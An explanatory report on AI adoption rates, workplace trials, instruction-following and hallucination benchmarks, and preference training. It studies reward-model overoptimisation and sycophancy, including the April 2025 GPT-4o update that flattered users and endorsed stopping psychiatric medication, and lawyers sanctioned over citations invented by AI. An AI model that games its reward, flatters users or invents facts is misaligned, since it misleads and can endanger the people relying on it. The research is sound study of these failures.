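The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said yes, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The figure was 17.3% in November 2025. AI use grew slightly faster than firms had expected. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys from December to May, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months.

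Older Census figures are much lower, largely because the Bureau asked a narrower question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the rate of AI use rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025. That implies a rate of about 9.6% in September, which nearly doubled in two months when the question changed. In manufacturing, the rate rose 159% between the two versions of the question.

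The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order. The survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, noted that the new term might affect the answers. He also charted the results by company size. In early October, the average over six surveys was 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees and 21.1% for those with five to nine.

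In the European Union, 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to figures from the statistics agency Eurostat reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Denmark had the highest rate, at 42%, and Romania the lowest, at 5.2%.

Both agencies' figures cover other kinds of AI as well as language models. The Census Bureau's examples of AI have included machine learning and voice recognition, so a firm whose only AI is a demand-forecasting model would count as an AI user. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 11.8% of EU businesses used AI to analyse written language, the most common use.

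Other sources give far higher rates. Allen compares the Census figures with the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers individual workers, and the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which covers executives. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) describes a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and payment data from the corporate-card company Ramp.

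| Source | Date | What it measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat | 2025 | EU firms with at least ten employees that use AI | 20% |
| Census Bureau | Sept.–Oct. 2026 | US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Nov. 2025 | US workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Nov. 2025 | Share of US workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
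| Ramp | Sept. 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Published Feb. 2026 | Firms in four countries that use AI | 69% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Nov. 2025 | Share of US workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI | Nearly 90% |

Much of the disagreement arises because some sources count firms and others count workers. If an economy had 99 firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 1,000, and only the large firm used AI, 1% of firms would use it, but about half of all workers would have an employer that did. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of workers.

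Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, applied both methods to Census data from November 2025 to January 2026. They found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when they weighted each firm by its number of employees. Weighting therefore explains only part of the gap between the Census rate and the 78% from the executives' survey.

Allen suggests several reasons for the rest. Executives may know more about their firm's use than whoever fills in the Census form, and about one in ten Census respondents said they did not know. Executives may also feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI. Businesses accustomed to the older Census question may still report only substantial use.

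The commercial figures come from less representative groups. In McKinsey's survey, 36% of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp covers only businesses in its own payment data, and it counts a business as using AI if it makes any payment for AI, even for one employee's subscription. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) described the Ramp figure as more than half of "all businesses", which Ramp's data cannot establish.

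Many firms that use AI use it lightly. Allen reports that 41% of American workers in the November 2025 survey used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it at work every day in the previous week. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI regularly, but average use was 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives predicted an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

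*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also found few job losses. Two-thirds of firms using AI used it to help workers with their tasks, and 2% reported cutting jobs. Employees sometimes used AI when their firm had not adopted it, and some firms had adopted AI that their employees did not use, so a yes-or-no question about whether a firm has adopted AI would not detect either case.

### Prompting, retrieval or fine-tuning

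The adoption rates don't show whether a firm writes prompts for a general model, connects the model to its own documents or trains its own. Which of these a firm does matters more than the adoption rate in judging the claim that instruction tuning spared companies from collecting training data.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build AI agents and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). They found that 70% relied on prompting existing models without training them further, and 68% kept their systems to at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

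These developers had decided to build agents, which need a capable general model, so they were not a random sample of businesses. A firm that sorts millions of support tickets might well choose a small fine-tuned classifier, and a study like this would not include it. No reliable figure seems to exist for the share of all firms that fine-tune.

OpenAI's records show that companies change the text the model receives instead of training it, as the kitchenware shop did with its refund policy. OpenAI's business products include "skills", which are reusable written instructions, and "plugins", which can combine skills with access to company data. In OpenAI's example, a sales plugin uses the team's playbook and its customer database to draft a proposal.

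At the top 10% of firms, 19% of weekly users used skills and 21% used plugins, compared with 3% and 9% at typical firms. Most people at a typical firm are presumably typing their own requests, and this kind of use benefits most directly from instruction tuning.

### Trials in workplaces

Unlike records and surveys, field trials can show how much work a company would have done without AI, if similar workers do the same job with and without it.

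The best-known study is *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, which first appeared in 2023 and was published in a journal in 2025. They followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company as it introduced an assistant that suggested replies during text chats. The agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. With the assistant, they resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less skilled and newer agents gained the most, while the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse help.

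Except in a small pilot, the company did not choose at random which agents got the assistant first. The researchers compared agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the large sample and gradual introduction make the result fairly convincing.

The study is much weaker evidence for instruction tuning. The assistant combined a GPT-3 model with further training on customer-service conversations, including data on which of the company's agents performed best. Most agents got it in late 2020 and early 2021, about when OpenAI first offered an instruction-following model as a beta. The 15% gain therefore shows what a company could achieve with GPT-3 and a lot of its own data. New agents may have gained so much because the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, which a general model would not have learned.

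*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, covering 4,867 developers. Developers with access to GitHub Copilot completed 26% more tasks, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. At the time, Copilot mainly suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. A base model is well suited to that job because the job consists of continuing a text.

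Two of the most encouraging workplace results come from tools that depended little on following written instructions. In both studies the comparison group worked without the tool, so the gains reflect the whole product, including its base model, its data and its integration into the worker's software. No published workplace trial seems to have compared a tuned model with the same model before tuning.

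Trials of general assistants are closer to how companies now use AI. For *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues studied 7,137 office workers at 66 firms for six months. They randomly chose some to receive an AI tool built into the programs they already used for email, meetings and documents. In the second half of the trial, the 80% of recipients who used the tool spent two hours less on email each week and worked less outside normal hours. But the researchers found no change in the number or kinds of tasks people did. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sold the tool, so bias toward their employer is unlikely to explain the lack of change.

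A shorter trial at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble found larger effects. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 of the company's professionals develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant. Judges rated the ideas of people working alone with AI about as highly as those of pairs without it. The trial was a one-day workshop on real business problems, so it shows what people can do when they concentrate on using AI, but not whether they keep it up in ordinary weeks.

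AI can also slow experts down. In a 2025 study by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Some of the 86% of Claude users who reported working faster may also have been mistaken.

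METR's trial was small and tested tools from early 2025, which are now far out of date. When METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the new results likely understated its benefit. In February 2026 METR said it would change the design. Such trials will become harder to run as more people refuse to work without AI.

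Even large gains in a trial may not show up in a company's results. In the Substack article *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, aleximas points out that trials usually cover narrow tasks and the researchers encourage people to use the tool and often train them. In ordinary workplaces, people choose when to use AI and may choose badly. A survey cited in the article found that only 36% of workers felt properly trained.

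Some of the difference also arises because a gain in one task is smaller when averaged over a whole firm. If customer support makes up 5% of a firm's work and becomes 15% more productive, the firm as a whole gains about 0.75%. An executive could easily miss a change of that size, or report it as no effect.

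## Tests of obedience to detailed instructions and of factual accuracy

A company that sends out a model's replies without reading them needs the model to follow every rule in its prompt and get its facts right. InstructGPT did neither reliably. Ouyang and colleagues reported three simple mistakes in the largest version: it went along with false premises, it hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer, and it did worse when a request contained several constraints. Researchers have since tested in great detail how models handle multiple constraints. They also measure whether models answer confidently when they don't have the answer.

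### The mistakes of 2022

InstructGPT generated several theories about why people should eat socks after meditating, including one, attributed to unnamed experts, that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The output included a caveat that no hard scientific evidence supported any of the theories, but it did not dispute the premise that people should eat socks.

When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT gave a long and annoyingly evasive answer, but it did eventually mention that the pumpkin might be obliterated. This was still much better than GPT-3's answer, which was that the cannonball would bounce off because a pumpkin is a strong magnet.

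The researchers noticed that InstructGPT had trouble with requests that combined multiple constraints, such as one for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also had trouble with single constraints that are hard for language models, such as writing a summary in a set number of sentences.

Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts as illustrations and did not count how often the mistakes occurred. They thought the hedging and the acceptance of false premises could be greatly reduced through adversarial data collection, in which people write prompts designed to make the model fail and developers train the model on them.

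### Rules that software can check

Checking the list of films would mean looking up the date and setting of all ten. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, avoids this work by using only constraints that a short program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning "AI" at least three times. It has 25 types of constraint and about 500 prompts, according to the literature review in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026). Leading models now score almost perfectly on it.

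A high IFEval score can be misleading because developers also use checking programs like IFEval's to reward models during training. IFBench (2025) therefore tests models on 58 new types of constraint and keeps these separate from the constraints used for training. Neither benchmark measures how well the model did the task itself. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) found that training on IFBench's companion dataset often led models to satisfy the constraints at the expense of the document they were supposed to write.

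Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, made the test harder by spreading one to three IFBench constraints over a conversation with 4 to 10 user messages. The model's final reply has to satisfy every constraint. The researchers kept a task only if a strong model had solved it at least once in eight attempts, so a low score can't be due to impossible requests.

The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of these tasks. On average, models passed 33.4% of the tasks that had a single constraint, 20.5% of those with two, and only 12.5% of those with three. The rate fell because the models had more constraints to miss, as individual constraints did not become noticeably harder to satisfy when there were more of them.

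Many of these constraints are unusual in business, such as putting a keyword at an exact position in the text. Xu and colleagues also tested models on 1,471 tasks with more ordinary requirements, such as keeping to a persona or a topic, and used AI judges to mark the answers. The models met 90.6% of the individual requirements. But a task had 6.8 requirements on average, and models met all of them in only 53.0% to 76.5% of tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 doing best. Changing the judge moved a model's score by about 7 points on average.

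Letting a model reason before it answers helps, but it uses more tokens. Reasoning raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B, an open model, from 22.3% to 37.6% on the tasks that software checked, while its responses grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. Google and Anthropic have released newer models since this test, and those may do better.

### How small failure rates add up

If a model keeps each of ten rules 98% of the time, and the failures are independent, it keeps all ten in

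$$0.98^{10}\approx 0.82$$

of its replies. A shop that sent 10,000 replies a month would break at least one rule in about 1,800 of them. The table gives the chance of keeping every rule for other cases.

| How often the model keeps each rule | 5 rules | 10 rules | 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested whether failures to follow different constraints are independent. She gave 15 models prompts with 1 to 12 constraints and checked the answers with software. For each pair of constraints, she calculated a correlation that would be 0 if the failures were independent and 1 if the two always failed together. The average was 0.067, so multiplying the success rates for individual constraints gives a reasonable approximation of how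 often a model follows all of them. The main exceptions were pairs of constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails every rule that relies on that number.

Multiplying success rates can still give the wrong result if the rates are averages over different models. With eight constraints, Vasileva's models satisfied each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time, but 41% raised to the eighth power is less than 0.1%. Much of the gap probably arises because the average combines strong and weak models. If one model satisfies each constraint 80% of the time and another 2%, their average is 41%, but the stronger model satisfies all eight in 17% of its answers, which brings the average for all eight to about 8%. A company should therefore test the model it plans to use.

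In Vasileva's test, each added constraint also made the others slightly harder to follow, lowering the average success rate per constraint to 92.2% of its previous level. Xu and colleagues found no such decline, but they tested only up to three format constraints. A company that measures a 98% success rate by testing its rules one at a time may therefore be too optimistic if it expects the model to follow all ten together 82% of the time.

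GPT-5.5 did best, but its chance of satisfying every constraint fell below half at seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, this happened at three or fewer. Having a model plan its answer first made no difference to these limits. Having it correct its own answer, or taking the best of five attempts, raised them by only one or two constraints. Business rules are usually easier to follow than Vasileva's constraints, which included avoiding a particular letter throughout an essay.

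### Long lists, long conversations and real prompts

A company's prompt can contain far more than 12 rules. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Eliav with 10 to 160 rules, in which, by 80 rules, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one. Even a model that kept each of 80 rules 94% of the time would break at least one in more than 99% of its answers. In IFScale, a 2025 test in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report, the best model included 68% of the words when given 500.

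Researchers disagree about whether an instruction's position in a list affects how reliably models follow it. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that most models followed instructions near the start of a list more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models did better with later ones. Vasileva found that position had almost no effect with up to 12 constraints. Position may matter more in longer lists, since models tested on IFScale failed to follow late instructions noticeably more often than early ones when given 150 to 200 instructions.

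Models follow rules less reliably in long conversations, but their compliance may not decline over short ones. Xu and colleagues found no decline over 4 to 10 user messages, even for constraints set in the first message. In SEQUOR, a test with 50-turn conversations, accuracy fell by more than 11% for a single constraint and more than 38% for several. Repeating the rules can help. In an earlier test with questions about images, restating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22.3 percentage points.

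Goldstein and colleagues compared rules for one section of a document with rules for the whole document. In one prompt, they asked for an article on ice hockey championships with one section in German. Each score below is the weighted share of requirements that a model met, so a model gets credit for a partly correct document.

| Model | Rules for single sections | Rules for the whole document |
|---|---|---|
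| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strongest models did much worse with rules for the whole document than with rules for specific parts, although the whole-document prompts had far fewer rules. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, did better with whole-document rules. A developer using one of the strongest models might get better results by attaching each rule to the part of the output it governs.

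Real business prompts combine these difficulties. AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark, uses instructions from working AI agents, including conditional rules and descriptions of software tools. According to Kutomanov, the best model tested followed fewer than 30% of these prompts completely. A single pass rate doesn't show which rules a model broke, and breaking the kitchenware shop's conditional rule about referring injuries to a human would matter much more than making a reply too long.

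AI judges can also make results look better than they are. In another experiment that Kutomanov describes, models received ten IFEval instructions at once. An AI judge rated 65.7% of answers as satisfying all ten, but a software check passed only 21.3%. A company that uses one model to check another's replies would be wise to use ordinary code for anything code can check.

Perfect obedience to written rules would not be enough for much office work, because people leave many of their wishes unstated. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks and none met its standard for employees. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user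 wanted. This is one writer's judgement, but working out what users want is the skill that OpenAI's labelers were trying to teach InstructGPT.

### Why models make up facts

A language model can follow every instruction about length and format and still invent facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. The researchers argue that training objectives would lead to such errors even if the training text contained no mistakes.

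A model can easily learn what a date looks like, but nothing else about a person predicts their birthday. If the training text mentions someone's birthday once or never, the model may have no basis for choosing the right date, yet a date is still the most probable continuation of "was born on".

Kalai and colleagues also blame the way developers grade models. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. TruthfulQA's combined measure, which counts only answers that are both true and informative, has a similar effect.

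Penalising wrong answers changes the incentive. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and no answer scores 0, then guessing with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p-c(1-p)$ on average. This is above zero only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, a penalty that might suit medical or legal advice, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

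### Confidence after preference training

To apply such a rule, a model must be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match its accuracy. For example, it should be right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Calibration alone doesn't prevent invented facts, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues. A base model with no information about a person's birthday might correctly give each of 365 dates the same low probability, but the software then picks one date, which will almost always be wrong. An instruction-tuned model could write "I don't know" instead, if its training rewarded that answer.

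Preference training can damage calibration. Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and these match their true chances of being right. If the reward model scores the first answer 0.1 higher, the formula behind direct preference optimization implies that training with InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02 multiplies that answer's odds by $e^5$, or about 148. Its probability rises to 99.6%, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is correct.

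This simplified calculation leaves out the pretraining text and assumes that training reaches its optimum, but it fits text-davinci-003's near-certainty in its survey answers.

A model can express more or less confidence depending on what raters reward. OpenAI's labelers rewarded admissions of uncertainty, and InstructGPT hedged too much. GPT-4o mini made the opposite error, expressing complete confidence about every help-desk ticket. Customers can't tell from either kind of wording how likely an answer is to be correct.

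### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 economically important subjects, which models answer without source documents. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it.

Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, also publishes a hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% therefore means that half of that group was wrong, not half of all answers. The table shows the results per 100 questions, calculated from the published scores, accuracies and hallucination rates.

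| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | About 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Which is better for a company depends on how much harm a mistake does. By these figures, Carbon is a better choice than Claude Opus 5.5 if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.6 times the benefit of a right one.

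The best models have improved a great deal in a year. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger.

However, more capable models don't always guess less. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 50% in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did very well on accuracy but had a hallucination rate of 59% in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon also guesses more than the earlier Argon.

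These rates are not comparable with the 21% that OpenAI's labelers found for InstructGPT and the 41% for GPT-3, which are shares of all answers on tasks where the prompt included the source text. A model given the text doesn't have to recall the facts, but it can still add something the text doesn't contain. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models that search for documents. Artificial Analysis now checks for such additions in a legal benchmark it runs with the company Harvey. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

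*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a court ordered attorneys to pay more than $110,000 in sanctions for errors of this kind, after they submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. By June 2026, a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. The article isn't fully reliable, since the 4.2% in its title conflicts with the 11% that Artificial Analysis published for Carbon. The rise in cases may be due to more lawyers using AI and courts checking more carefully, so it doesn't show that models had become less accurate. Looking up all 23 cases and quotations would have taken the attorneys less than four hours at ten minutes each.

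## What happens when a model is trained for approval

In the last step of InstructGPT's training, the model learned to write answers that a reward model scored highly. The reward model only predicted what labelers would prefer and was right about 72% of the time, which is accurate enough to teach a model to attempt the right task. But as the model gets better at raising its score, more of the gain can come from the reward model's mistakes. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving and then get worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

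OpenAI's main protection was the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues tried different penalty coefficients and had labelers rate the results. Ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. At 2, an answer with a log-ratio of 15 would lose 30 points of reward, compared with 0.3 at 0.02, so the model could hardly change. At 0, the model could drift into kinds of text that the reward model had never learned to judge. The ratings don't prove that this drift caused the poor results at 0, but OpenAI researchers measured the effect directly later that year.

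### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Paying people to rate outputs at every stage of training would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

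They did this with reinforcement learning and also with a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the software keeps the one the proxy scores highest. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast answers improve at first, and $\beta$ (not the KL coefficient) sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. In an invented example where $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the peak is at $d=2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers and raises the gold score by 1 standard deviation. Picking the best of 60,000 answers raises it by only 0.66 standard deviations, although the proxy rates the chosen answer higher.

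Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies remained more reliable under optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers, but their quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point as a smaller model's.

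Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimisation produces text unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They had seen this in other InstructGPT experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the true quality plus unrelated noise of equal variance, both normally distributed, half of any increase in the score would be real, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall.

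In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty did no more than stopping the training early. This may be consistent with the InstructGPT result, because OpenAI trained InstructGPT for a set number of episodes, and a model without a penalty may have trained past its best point. Gao and colleagues also warned that their finding might depend on the training settings.

More human comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with

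$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by less than 3%. The pattern held even when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

Both studies treat the gold model's judgement as correct. Real raters add another source of error because they don't always choose the answer that would serve them best, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't correct it.

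### Longer answers

Scale AI found that text-davinci-003 wrote about 65% more than text-davinci-002. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated why reinforcement learning makes answers longer. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from something other than length, they compared the rewards for answers of similar length before and after training. They also trained models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. AI annotators compared both kinds of model with the supervised model from which training had started.

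| Task | Average tokens before and after normal training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, normal reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversation | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as a reward model trained on preferences. The annotators may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model won only 48% of comparisons on general questions, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Some of the length added by that training was probably useful. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty stopped the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it added description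 instead.

The bias towards longer answers is weaker in some newer reward models and reversed in others. *PIKA* (2025) reports that the answers a reward model chose were only 7.5% longer on average than those it rejected. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on short and long versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems. An older model scored the long versions higher, while several of the best recent ones scored them lower, sometimes so much lower that a short wrong answer outscored a long correct one. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five AI judges tested favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones.

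### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions from users who first described their views. The models tended to choose the answer that matched those views, and larger models did this more.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) then tested five commercial assistants on more realistic requests. The assistants praised an argument more if the user said they liked it. When a user challenged an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. LLaMA 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least.

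To find out whether human feedback had taught models to agree with users, the researchers analysed 15,000 of the comparisons Anthropic had collected for training. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

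Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time. These agreeable answers were the best of 4,096 attempts, so they were much more persuasive than usual. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must also have contributed.

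Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with sound claims from agreement with claims that needed correcting. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where agreeing was reasonable.

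The preference also depended on who was judging. When users made invalid moral claims, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while annotators for a dataset about people's differing values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The Arena voters were judging replies to their own messages, whereas InstructGPT's labelers judged replies to other people's messages and so may have had less reason to reward flattery than ChatGPT's users later did.

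### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted replies in which it flattered them or endorsed dangerous decisions, including one that congratulated someone for stopping psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial in separate tests, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier OpenAI note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

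OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The model generally did well on standard tests of its behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to back up their impression, and it released the model because users had responded well. It has since said it would add such tests and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when user trials look good.

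OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't measure how much each change contributed. The incident is still the clearest public example of over-optimisation in a real product, because users' approval rose in testing while the quality of the advice fell.

Sycophancy varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2024 and early 2026 on 3,298 messages designed to draw out agreement. The models wrongly agreed between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time, with some Claude models near the bottom of that range. On average, they wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14% from users who seemed open to it. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user to the prompt raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4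 for GPT-4o mini. The messages were deliberately difficult, so rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. The low scores show that a developer can train a helpful assistant without making it very sycophantic.

### Less variety

Preference training can make a model's outputs more alike because it magnifies small differences in reward, which is also why it can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of five advertising slogans, and the reward model scores them 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. These scores imply that people would choose the best slogan over the worst only 52% of the time. Yet under the formula behind direct preference optimization, with InstructGPT's KL coefficient of 0.02, the trained model would write the best slogan 64% of the time and the worst about 1% of the time. Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly.

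A series of online posts in 2022 described "mode collapse" in text-davinci-002, which kept producing the same few outputs. Their author blamed RLHF, and discussed the idea with dozens of people for months before learning that OpenAI had trained the model with FeedME, a form of supervised fine-tuning. The observations were still sound, and the author thought RLHF could cause the same problem. But supervised training can also narrow a model's outputs, as it did here, particularly if many of the examples come from models that have already become repetitive.

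Ouyang and colleagues' bias tests, in which a model chooses between two sentences, give some support for this. Lower scores mean that a 175-billion-parameter model was more certain of its choices:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
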